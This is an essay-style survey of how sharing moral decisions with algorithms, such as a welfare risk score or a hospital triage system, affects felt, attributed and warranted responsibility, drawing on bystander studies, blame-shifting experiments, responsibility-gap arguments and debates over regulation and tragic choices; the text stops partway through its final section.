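# Moral comfort and the diffusion of responsibility in decisions shared by people and machines

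## What it means to share a moral decision with a machine

In a blended decision, a person and a machine each contribute part of the moral judgement. Judges in several US states, for example, consult a computed risk score before they pass sentence. The person may feel less guilt about the result than if they had decided alone, or may find the choice itself easier to bear, and this relief is called moral comfort. Onlookers may also blame the person less. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a related effect called diffusion of responsibility, in which each participant feels less responsible when several take part in an act or a failure to act. When one of the participants is a machine, some writers regard the relief as an escape that needs regulating, some think it is occasionally worth having, and others hold that no responsibility has actually shifted.

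### The caseworker and the risk score

Suppose a city benefits office uses software that scores each household from 0 to 100 on how likely it is that the office is overpaying it. Staff review every household that scores above 80. A caseworker sees that one family scored 87 and that the mother's reported income has two gaps, and approves stopping the payments. Her supervisor signs the letter. Six weeks later, when the family is already behind on rent, the office learns that the gaps came from irregular shifts and that the family was entitled to every payment.

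At least five contributions went into that stop, and each involves a judgement that matters morally.

| Step | Who or what contributes | The judgement involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting | The department, which chose the records that the software reads | Which families to inspect, and what counts as a warning sign |
| Ranking | The software | How suspicious this family looks next to the others |
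| Setting the threshold | A manager | How many honest families to put through a review in order to find one overpayment |
| Approving | The caseworker | Whether to stop this family's money now, before anyone has spoken to them |
| Signing | The supervisor | Whether the office will stand behind the result |

The threshold is easy to overlook, because the manager chose it months earlier and had no particular family in mind. In an example from a Machine Learning for Science post (2021), someone resolves to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30% chance of rain, and from then on just follows the forecast on their phone. The puzzle is who decides on a given morning, and when the decision was made. The post rejects the usual answer that the person has surrendered the decision to an algorithm. The puzzle is harder in the benefits office, where one person sets the rule and another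 follows it.

A mistaken stop would cause hardship, but the engineers estimated overpayment and left hardship to the office. The manager picked 80 because that was as many files as the staff could read. The caseworker assumed that a score as high as 87 already allowed for how the family would cope. The supervisor checked that the form was complete. The office treated the risk to the family as acceptable, yet each of these people can sincerely point to somebody else. This is a dark area, meaning a part of a blended decision where nobody can say who judged what, so nobody has to answer for it.

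The caseworker's supposition is realistic. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee an AI system, participants appeared to treat the AI as a moral agent. The study warns that overseers who do this may wrongly assume that the AI's recommendations already take moral considerations into account. The family faces a different problem. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes an applicant who cannot ask the computer for its reasons, gains nothing by blaming it, and may not know which person to petition.

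Part of this trouble is older than risk scores, and philosophers call it the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates the problem with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing and overconfidence all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. They could at least question everybody involved, which is not possible when one of the contributors is a risk score.

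### Delegation, advice and approval

Moral competence means a person's ability to notice what matters in a moral decision, weigh it, act on it and justify the result. The software in the benefits office helps with noticing, since it can find patterns across thousands of files that no caseworker would see. Its score also does some of the weighing, although nobody designed it to weigh a family's rent against public spending. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, use the term implicit moral machine for a system like this, which is not designed to resolve moral dilemmas but can hurt people through its mistakes. A score alone does not justify a decision. A language model could write a fluent justification on request, but that would not make it a moral agent on the dominant philosophical accounts. *Don't blame me* summarises these accounts as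 reserving moral agency for human beings with certain capacities, which excludes very young children and animals as well as computers.

The caseworker has to use more of her own competence in some arrangements than in others, and one way to tell the arrangements apart is by what happens if she does nothing.

Under full delegation she has no part in the decision. The software stops the payments of every household above 80, and no member of staff opens the file. In a sense people still made the decision, but they made it earlier. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, discusses a nurse who correctly applies guidelines that turn out to be bad. On this view, as long as the nurse had a legitimate role, the nurse has done nothing wrong, and responsibility traces back to whoever wrote the guidelines. By the same reasoning, responsibility for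 a fully automatic stop traces back to the manager and the department.

When a machine advises, the caseworker still makes the decision. She sees the score next to the rest of the file, and if she does nothing, the family keeps its money. The nurse's defence is weaker for her because no rule requires her to stop the payments at a score of 87.

Human approval falls between these arrangements. The software proposes the stop and the caseworker confirms or rejects it. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors a machine's decisions and can correct or stop them. Her role depends on what happens if she does nothing, although an organisation chart would show a human in charge either way. If the proposal lapses unless she confirms it, she is close to being an adviser's client. If it takes effect at midnight unless she objects, the arrangement is close to full delegation, with her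 as an observer.

### Felt, attributed and warranted responsibility

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, which usually means having some control over it. They must know, and be able to consider, what their action may lead to (philosophers call this the epistemic condition). They must also be free to act otherwise.

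The caseworker's approval stopped the money, so she has a causal connection to the harm, though it is less clear how much she contributed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) separates role responsibility (the duties for which an operator is accountable to others) from causal responsibility (the operator's actual contribution to the joint result of human and machine). The caseworker clearly has role responsibility, because approving stops is her job, but her causal responsibility might be slight if she almost never departs from the score.

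The caseworker's knowledge is also limited, much like that of American judges who used risk scores. The Stanford entry describes a 2016 investigation which showed that these judges did not fully understand how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. But ignorance is only a partial excuse. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which deals with civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, treats people as reckless if they can foresee harm and do nothing to prevent it, and as negligent if they fail to consider probable harm. Even without understanding the statistical model, the caseworker can see that a family without benefits may miss its rent.

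The same work also requires freedom, meaning that a blameworthy person must be able to intervene and have autonomy over the decision. A caseworker who has ninety seconds per file, and whose manager reprimands staff for overruling the software, is less able to intervene and has less autonomy than the procedure suggests.

Applying these conditions carefully gives her warranted responsibility, which is the responsibility she bears whatever she or anyone else thinks. Perhaps she bears a modest share and the manager a larger one. Her felt responsibility is how responsible she takes herself to be, and it may be very different. She may shrug the episode off, thinking that the score was 87 and anybody would have approved. Her attributed responsibility is how responsible other people hold her to be, which they show through blame, punishment or reward. If a local newspaper prints her name and readers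 demand that the office dismiss her, her attributed responsibility is high while her felt responsibility is close to zero.

Researchers can ask people how responsible they feel and observe whom people punish. No experiment can measure warranted responsibility, because that requires an argument about what a person could control and should have known. So a finding that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine doesn't show whether they are mistaken. Moral comfort is a feeling, and it can be accurate. A caseworker who had no way to stop the payments from ending would be right to feel relieved of some guilt.

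In nursing ethics, "moral comfort" has a different meaning. Zagheri-Tafreshi, Etemadi and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Courage as a Predictor of Moral Comfort in Critical Care Nurses*, trace that usage to Wurzbach in 1996 and describe an ease that arises when a nurse's ethical beliefs and professional actions agree. A nurse earns that ease by acting on her beliefs, whereas the caseworker gets hers by sharing the decision or handing it over. A closer term is "moral complacency", which *The perfect technological storm* uses for a state in which intelligent machines lull people into abdicating responsibility for decisions. That term already implies that the state is bad, but "moral comfort" does not, so whether the relief is a bad thing still has to be argued.

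### What people do without machines

Much of the expectation that machines will dilute responsibility comes from research on people sharing decisions with other people.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students alone in small rooms to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. Each student then heard another participant, actually a recording, who seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and to 31% among those who believed four others were, and the average response time rose from 52 seconds to 166.

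The students who stayed in their rooms were not callous, as many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané proposed that responsibility for helping and potential blame for not helping are both spread over everyone present, and that each bystander can suppose somebody else is already doing something. This last assumption closely resembles the caseworker's assumption that the score already accounts for the family's hardship.

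The experiment measured how quickly people acted, however, and the fall in felt responsibility is inferred from their slowness. When asked afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that it had made no difference to what they did. If that is typical, people are bad at recognizing their own diffusion of responsibility, which is a problem for any study that relies on asking them. The samples were also small, with 13 students in the largest-group condition. One variation, with only five students, is particularly relevant to machines. Believing that the other bystander was a premedical student with emergency-ward experience did not slow people down, so there was no sign that a more expert companion relieved them of more responsibility. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* explains that the murder that prompted the research, that of Kitty Genovese in New York,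 did not happen as the newspapers reported, but the experiment doesn't depend on their account.

Unlike a bystander who fails to act, the caseworker acts and has someone or something to share the blame, so economics offers a better comparison. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich divide 20 points, worth real money, in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and left the other two with 1 each. Player A could also let B choose. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

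If A delegated and B chose unfairly, the punishers mainly punished B, and A received almost no punishment. Players in A's position understood this, and delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not. About four in ten of the Bs who were given the choice chose unfairly, so delegating also earned A the most. When the researchers repeated the game over ten periods, the punishers did not learn to punish the delegators, and delegation became more common.

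In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with probability 0.4. This shifted some responsibility away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. The die is the closest thing to a machine in these experiments, but the resemblance is weak because there is no reason to think a die would choose better than the person who rolls it.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring a player's responsibility by how much the player's action changed the probability of the unfair result. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. In the benefits office, if caseworkers approve 98 of every 100 stops that the software proposes, the proposal alone brings the chance of a stop to 98%, and the caseworker's approval adds the last two points. But the measure was built to predict whom people punish, so it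 may not be a fair way to judge how responsible she is.

People do not always punish in proportion to power, either. Oexl and Grossman (2012) gave an intermediary a choice between only two outcomes, both unfair. Punishment of the intermediary still rose compared with cases where the dictator (the player who controls the money) chose an unfair outcome directly. It did not rise when the intermediary merely triggered a random draw. A caseworker who has only bad options may therefore attract blame simply for choosing one.

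Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied "moral wiggle room", which lets people act selfishly without looking selfish, even to themselves. In their best-known design, a dictator chose between two payments and could find out, free of charge, what each would leave for the other player. Many chose not to look and took the larger payment. Bartling and Fischbacher describe the result as similar to that of Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), where chance sometimes imposed the bad outcome. Recipients could not tell when it had, and dictators tended to choose the bad outcome themselves when it could be blamed on chance. A caseworker who never asks how the software arrived at 87 has the same kind of wiggle room.

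The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement covers most of these cases. People usually keep to their moral standards because breaking them brings self-reproach, and moral disengagement is the set of ways they prevent that self-reproach. They displace responsibility onto whoever gave the order, or diffuse it across a group. They use euphemisms, such as "rightsizing" for layoffs. Dividing the labour also helps, because each person can concentrate on doing one task properly and lose sight of what the tasks add up to. The benefits office already made nearly all of these possible before it installed the software. So a study that finds disengagement in an office with a risk score needs to compare it with the same office without one.

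### The responsibility gap

All of those studies concern what people feel, do or punish. Whether a machine can reduce the responsibility that people actually bear is a separate question, and the best-known argument that it can dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting and someone loses a lot of money. The elevator had been adjusting its own program to the traffic in the building. Matthias's reasoning about such machines goes roughly like this:

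1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody meets that condition. The operator does when the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer does when it fails to.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
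4. Human supervision cannot always restore control, because the machine may have more information than its supervisor or work too fast to follow.
5. So for a growing class of harms nobody can justly be held responsible, and society is unlikely to give up the machines that cause them.

Matthias accepts that some harms have no culprit. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, society treats the loss as an accident and absorbs the cost. Learning machines pose a problem because they make such cases less rare.

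Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar point by elimination. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who could be responsible. He argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a system that learns and makes its own choices will do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming the commanding officer is unfair because the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. The machine cannot be responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias, by contrast, expects learning machines to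 remain in use and argues that we must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in morality and law.

Critics have since disputed several of these steps. Sparrow anticipates a further objection, that the argument does not apply to someone like the caseworker, who had the final say, because the elevator's passengers had no one in her role. A fighter pilot may decide personally whether to fire but still rely on a computer to identify which shapes on the screen are enemies. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the identification is wrong. The caseworker relied on the number 87 in much the same way, though she had more time than a pilot and could have telephoned the family.

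## The view that shared decisions let people escape responsibility

A caseworker who never telephoned a family may still feel at ease because the software scored them at 87. Several philosophers and engineers think this is the main danger of decisions shared by people and machines. They mostly accept that a machine can sort files better than a tired person can, but they worry that someone who owes the family care and an explanation can stop feeling that she owes either, without being held to account. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) fears that military commanders could likewise use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement, and considers this more pressing than the chance that machines will acquire moral standing.

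### How the escape works

A machine can put distance between the person who decides and the person who suffers. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, illustrates this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. By her account, 70% of them refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% did when the learner was out of sight and out of contact. The equipment in those experiments made no judgments, so the figures show only the effect of distance. An office that stops payments by letter already separates its caseworkers from the people affected. Software adds a number at the top of the file, and the caseworker can decide without reading further.

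The number also looks like someone else's opinion. Airline pilots ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight automation, and Cummings cites research that found people are most inclined to see a will in a system that acts by itself and gives little feedback. In another study she describes, 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, although they knew more about computers than most people. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may treat an AI system as a kind of expert and follow it without scrutiny. A caseworker who thinks this way can believe that someone else has already considered the family's case.

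If the stop turns out to be wrong, it's hard to reconstruct who judged what. The family, like the applicant described on the Blog of the APA, may have nobody to ask for reasons. This uncertainty also suits the caseworker, who can't tell whether her approval made any difference and doesn't need to find out.

By now she also has the excuse that the system decided. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* observes that people who talk like this still take part in the decision, but have moved enough of it to the technology to be able to say "it is not my responsibility". The caseworker can tell herself this, which lowers her felt responsibility, and can tell her supervisor or a newspaper, which may lower the responsibility they attribute to her. On the view that she is escaping responsibility, neither use of the excuse changes her warranted responsibility.

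Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, connect this to Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. They expect AI to make four of its mechanisms more likely: justifying harm by a higher purpose, displacing or diffusing responsibility, ignoring consequences and dehumanising the victim. They rely partly on a 2023 study by Nichol and colleagues of people who develop machine learning for medicine. Many of these developers put a "moral distance" between their work and any harm that came of it. If that attitude is common, it is even riskier for the caseworker to trust that the score already allowed for hardship.

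### What comfort could do to a choice

This relief could change what the caseworker does. Suppose she can approve the stop now and go home, or stay another hour and try to reach the mother. In invented units, going home is worth 3 to her, and guilt over an unchecked stop would take away 5 if she felt fully responsible. Going home would leave her 2 worse off, so she stays. If the score on her screen makes her feel half as responsible, the guilt takes away only 2.5. Going home then leaves her 0.5 better off, so she leaves without trying to reach the mother.

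She goes home when *g* is greater than *r* × *c*, where *g* is the gain, *c* is her guilt at full felt responsibility, and *r* is the share of responsibility she feels, from 0 to 1. With these numbers, she goes home only when *r* is below 0.6, so a fall from 1 to 0.7 would give her some comfort without changing what she does. The effect also depends on who is at the desk. When *r* is 0.5, a colleague whose full guilt would be 8 still stays, since a guilt of 4 outweighs the gain of 3, and one whose full guilt would be 2 would have gone home even at full responsibility. At this value of *r*, comfort changes the conduct only of people whose full guilt would be between 3 and 6.

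The caseworker in this model also has a reason to bring in the machine. Her payoff is 0 if she stays to make the call and 0.5 if she goes home with the score on her screen, so she would give up anything less than 0.5 to have the machine's score. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, studies whether people hand selfish decisions to an AI to reduce what it calls "moral costs". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) concludes from a laboratory experiment that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people, which would make the temptation to bring in a machine stronger.

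The model assumes that guilt falls in proportion to felt responsibility and that the caseworker foresees this, because relief that arrives only after the letter has gone out can't have influenced her. It also assumes that she will weigh guilt against other considerations, though many people would refuse even to consider stopping a family's money unchecked. The model leaves out other people's reactions. If she expected a reprimand that would make her worse off by more than 0.5, she would stay at her desk.

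The weakest assumption is probably that the score changes only *r*. A good score is also evidence. If a score of 87 means that the office is very likely overpaying this family, then a stop is less likely to hurt anyone unjustly, so *c* itself falls and she has a good reason to feel less guilty. If she goes home earlier once the software arrives, that alone doesn't show whether she is better informed or just more comfortable.

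### Complacency and buffers

Marten Kaas calls the state she is drifting towards moral complacency. *The perfect technological storm* borrows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, which is calculation, and judgement, which involves ethical commitment and responsible action. Machines are extremely good at reckoning but do not judge. The 87 is a reckoning about overpayment. Deciding whether to stop a family's money because of it requires judgement, and a complacent office uses the reckoning instead.

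Kaas thinks three problems together make people complacent: the machines are opaque, people trust them too much, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what they do. These problems could make one another worse. A caseworker who can't see how the software arrived at 87 has little to check the number against, and if she trusts the software anyway, she won't try. If nobody knows whose job it was to check, she has no particular reason to think it was hers.

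Overtrust, also known as automation bias, is fairly easy to produce in a laboratory. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect automated instructions, even though they had contrary evidence in front of them and could have checked. But someone can make that mistake and feel entirely responsible for it, so overtrust alone isn't moral complacency.

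The difficulty of ascribing responsibility complicates the charge of complacency, which assumes that people have abdicated a responsibility they really have. If Matthias is right that nobody is responsible for some of the harms learning machines cause, then people who feel relieved about those harms have abdicated nothing. The charge is justified only where people have lost track of a responsibility that exists, as they did in the benefits office.

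Cummings had described something similar eighteen years earlier, but put more of the blame on the design of screens. She argues that an interface can create a moral buffer, a form of psychological distancing that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguishes the buffer, which is an artefact or process, from the moral disengagement it makes easier. One of her examples is a military planning tool whose help function appears as a cheerful cartoon dog. She suspects that the dog makes it easier to feel detached while planning to kill people, though she reports no test of this.

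Her better example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend that doctors use it only for consultation when they consider withdrawing life support. It predicts well for groups of patients, but that doesn't mean it predicts well for an individual patient. Cummings imagines that if the system's recommendations kept proving accurate and the staff had too much to do, they could gradually come to follow those recommendations by default. A doctor could then say that the computer made the decision. The scenario is plausible because no one in it ever chooses to hand the decision over, but it is hypothetical, and Cummings doesn't report any doctor who reasoned this way.

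### Laundering and ethics sinks

Some people involve others in a decision so that they can avoid responsibility for it. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. Their paper, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, begins with the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid a row, she appoints a committee whose members she knows agree with her, and when colleagues complain, she answers that the committee decided.

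The chair meets all five conditions of their definition. She is morally responsible for the curriculum. She gives the committee a part in causing the result. She lets people believe that the committee has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality. This hides how much of the result she caused herself, so she fails to account adequately for the curriculum.

That failure is most of what makes the chair's conduct wrong. According to Rubel and colleagues, being responsible for something means being someone others may fairly ask for reasons, and the chair has made sure that they ask the wrong party. She has wronged them even if the subject deserved to go. Another chair might appoint the same committee because she believes the department should be run democratically. She would not be laundering anything, even if she could predict the vote, because setting up the committee is the act she has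 to explain.

People can also escape responsibility by relying on software instead of a committee. The Houston school district used a proprietary score to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and in the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers whom the score marked as ineffective. Teachers could not audit their scores. The district also would not correct a mistake in a single score, because it would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for everybody, which could have changed other teachers' results. It defended the software as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that student progress differs from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district was giving dismissed teachers a faulty explanation.

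Their discussion of Uber shows how narrowly they define the concept. The company's app reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings goal. This may well be manipulative, but it isn't laundering, because Uber is open about the tactic. The app also predicts higher "surge" fares at busy times. When drivers respond, they make the surge less likely, and some arrive to find ordinary fares. Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market was setting the price. Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering, because Uber had designed the surge system and used the prediction to bring the drivers out.

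They also apply the idea to Matthias's argument. Suppose a manufacturer sells a learning toy without testing it fully, the toy knocks over a toddler, and the manufacturer says that nobody could have foreseen what the toy would learn. The manufacturer would then be using the responsibility gap itself to launder its agency.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a machine for a moral agent. Unlike the university chair, the people involved may not know what they are doing. In Matthias's elevator case, everyone can see that the search for a culprit has failed, whereas in an ethics sink people stop searching early because the machine seems to be responsible.

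Schmitz and Bryson think that no machine can be held to account. Bureaucracies hold people to account through penalties they mind, such as losing rank or spending part of a limited life in jail. Engineers can build a system that responds to incentives, but they can just as easily change it so that it doesn't. Deleting a program that misbehaves therefore doesn't punish it. People may still see the deletion as a punishment, or infer from a human-like interface that somebody is in there. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* adds a commercial cause, which is that technology companies encourage business leaders to think they can delegate ethics to machines. It offers this as an impression from experience, without measurements.

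Schmitz and Bryson don't object to relief itself. Civil servants have long accepted narrow discretion in return for little blame when they follow the rules. Schmitz and Bryson consider this bargain legitimate as long as responsibility passes up a chain to people whom voters can remove, but the chain ends if responsibility passes to a machine.

| Idea | Who escapes | What falls or goes missing | Must people mistake the machine for a moral agent? |
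| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral complacency | Anyone who relies on the machine | Mainly felt responsibility | No, too much trust is enough |
| Moral buffer | The person at the screen | Mainly felt responsibility | No, though it makes the buffer stronger |
| Agency laundering | Whoever had the authority and brought the machine in | Attributed responsibility | No, since a committee works just as well |
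| Ethics sink | Potentially everyone in the chain | Attributed responsibility | Yes |

### Drifting into comfort and building it

In her first month the caseworker telephones every family. The score usually turns out to be right, the files pile up, and by the summer she telephones nobody, though she never decided to give up the calls. Moral complacency and the moral buffer describe her well, but her department may be doing something different. Perhaps it bought the software partly so that no official would have to defend an individual stop. If so, it created the comfort on purpose. It can still say that a person approves every case, while the caseworker says that the software gave a score of 87.

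The department's comfort may not extend to its staff. Elish (2019) examines accidents in which accountability shifted from a system's automated parts and the people who indirectly controlled them to the nearest human operator, who had limited knowledge and control. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone. A caseworker who gives approval could easily become one if the newspaper learns of the story.

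The designer of an interface may help people escape responsibility without intending to. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, the researcher Nils Köbis explains that an interface that accepts vague orders, such as "just get the job done", can encourage people to offload responsibility while keeping the benefits. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, summarised in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people asked for more dishonesty when they could set a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. A designer might add a box for general goals just because it is convenient.

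Intention matters more for deciding how harshly to judge the department than for finding the problem. None of the five conditions for agency laundering includes an intention to mislead, and an investigator would struggle to prove one, because the department can always reply, probably truthfully, that it bought the software to save money. De Fine Licht (2026), who writes about careless AI-generated work in offices, prefers structural reform and support for workers to punishment, and reserves sanctions for high-stakes settings and for repeated, deliberate offloading. A similar approach would suit the benefits office. A shorter queue would probably help the caseworker's conscience more than a fine, but a department that keeps ignoring complaints about unexplained stops no longer has an innocent explanation.

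### From escape to regulation

None of this yet shows that anyone should legislate. To get that far, the argument needs something like the following steps.

1. People who share a morally serious decision with a machine often feel less responsible for it than if they had decided alone. (Empirical)
2. Other people often blame them less, or can't find the person they should be questioning. (Empirical)
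3. People who feel less responsible, or who expect less blame, take less care and do more harm. (Empirical)
4. Those who choose, run and use the machine remain responsible for what it helps them do, so much of their relief is unwarranted. (Moral)
5. Those who make a serious decision owe the people it harms an explanation from someone who will answer for it. (Moral)
6. Individuals and organisations won't correct this unprompted, because the relief is pleasant and avoiding questions saves money. (Empirical)
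7. Rules about how organisations design and use these systems can restore responsibility at a reasonable cost. (Empirical, except for what counts as reasonable)
8. Governments should prevent serious wrongs when they can do so at a reasonable cost. (Moral)
9. So governments should regulate how people and machines share morally serious decisions.

Experiments can test the claims about feeling, blame and conduct, and the results are mixed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), for instance, participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. If this result is typical, fear of blame might keep the caseworker at her desk even though her guilt has halved.

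Matthias would deny that people remain responsible for what some learning machines do. Defenders of delegation could accept that the caseworker remains responsible and still argue that relief from a truly tragic choice is sometimes worth having.

Unlike the other premises, the duty to explain doesn't depend on anyone feeling comfortable or behaving worse. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that outsourcing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument concerns people such as judges and doctors, who already owe something to those they decide about. In her view, outsourcing degrades both the people who receive these decisions and those who hand them over. If she is right, the case for regulation could hold even if the experiments on felt responsibility failed completely. That narrower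 case would support a right to a human decision and to reasons in certain relationships, but it would not justify restricting a machine merely because it makes its users feel better.

Another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings also reports, gives some reason to think rules would work. People who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of automation bias and performed better overall. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces ethical failures to human design choices and accountability arrangements, which rules can at least address. Schmitz and Bryson go further and say that ethics sinks are always the product of design decisions. They want every outcome to be traceable to a person who has both real discretion and something to lose, because a person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose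 but no real discretion.

Requiring reasons also has a weakness, since people can invent them afterward. Rubel and colleagues commend a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that trial judges may consult a risk score only if independent factors support the sentence. But they concede that the judge in that case may have been confabulating, giving his own reasons for a conclusion the score had already suggested. A caseworker could quickly learn to do the same, and would probably feel better about the decision as a result.

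Adding people to a decision might make matters worse, because responsibility diffuses across a group. Cummings thinks a computer probably counts as another member of that group, and she suggests designing systems so that each decision involves as few people as possible. A law requiring a second signature on every stop would instead add a person to each decision, giving the caseworker another colleague to blame.

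## The view that relief from responsibility is sometimes good

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that some choices are so painful, and so far from having a right answer, that people may do better to hand them to a machine and accept that nobody will be responsible for the result. For these choices, he rejects the assumption behind rules about signatures and recorded reasons that somebody ought to be responsible for a decision.

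### Tragic choices

Suppose a doctor has two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, and has the time and resources to save only one. Normally she has a duty to save both. Danaher calls a choice like this tragic, meaning that two or more moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. The doctor still feels that she owed something to the patient who died, and philosophers call this unmet obligation a moral remainder.

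Some philosophers deny that there is a remainder. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, accept that the duties conflict but think the doctor can resolve the conflict by comparing the benefits. On this view, if saving the younger patient would add 20 years of healthy life and saving the older one would add 5, she should save the younger one.

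Danaher answers with the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. Someone who believes they married on a Friday drops the belief when they find that the date was a Saturday. But someone who wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, and picks Aruba, may enjoy it and still wonder about New York. Danaher adds two reasons from Lisa Tessman. Values such as freedom and security don't obviously reduce to a single scale, and each person is unique, so a doctor can't trade her duty to one patient for her duty to another.

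The comparison relies heavily on how these choices feel, and feelings of guilt can be mistaken. Danaher's fallback is that it may be enough if people's values seem to them to conflict in this way, or if they aren't sure whether they do, because the doubt will trouble them either way. This protects his claim about felt responsibility, but it does less for his conclusion that sometimes nobody should have to answer for the choice, which is a claim about warranted responsibility.

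### Three ways of coping

Danaher describes three strategies for living with tragic choices. In one, illusionism, people convince themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, like someone who worries about climate change but keeps taking international flights. The doctor could tell herself that the count of healthy years settled everything. This would keep her cheerful and able to see the next patient, but it would require her to ignore something true, and it may stop working if she faces the same conflict every night. Danaher counts the philosophical arguments that moral dilemmas don't exist as sophisticated illusionism, which is a little unfair, since there is no illusion if those arguments are right.

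Delegation means getting someone or something else to choose. Danaher's example is two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field and take the dispute to an arbitrator. Following Joseph Raz's theory of legal authority, he says the arbitrator's service is to do the moral reasoning for them, so an arbitrator who told them to "divide it fairly" would be no use. But someone else then has to bear the burden. Danaher points to Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatising posts so that other users don't have to. People who delegate everything may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

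The remaining strategy, responsibilisation, is to make the choice and live with it. Most people admire this, and it develops moral agency. But a choice with no right answer will always look wrong to somebody, so critics may punish the doctor merely for resolving the conflict differently than they would have. Danaher also cites Elish's moral crumple zones as a warning that people who rush to hold someone responsible can pick the wrong person.

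*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) gives some idea of how heavy this burden is. It analyses 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made that decision, while in France the doctors had made it. The American parents commonly spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution", but none of the French parents expressed guilt.

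French and American hospitals differ in other ways, including how much continuity of care they offer, so the researchers also ran experiments in which Cornell students imagined being the parents. In one, students who chose to withdraw treatment rated their negative feelings at 7.35 out of 9, compared with 6.61 for students whose doctors explained both options and then chose withdrawal. The students who chose hated having to do so, but they showed little wish to let the doctors choose instead. Choosing was a real burden, though the difference in negative feelings was modest. Whenever someone else made the choice, it was a human doctor, so the study can't show whether a machine would bring the same relief.

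### What the machine adds

The French doctors may have relieved the parents by taking on distress themselves. Danaher's main point is that a machine would feel no such distress. Suppose that a hospital in the early months of COVID-19 has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. It could spare its doctors by appointing a colleague to make all such choices, but that colleague would then bear the distress of every one. A system that ranked the patients would feel nothing. The doctor would connect the ventilator to the patient the system selected and do what she could for the other.

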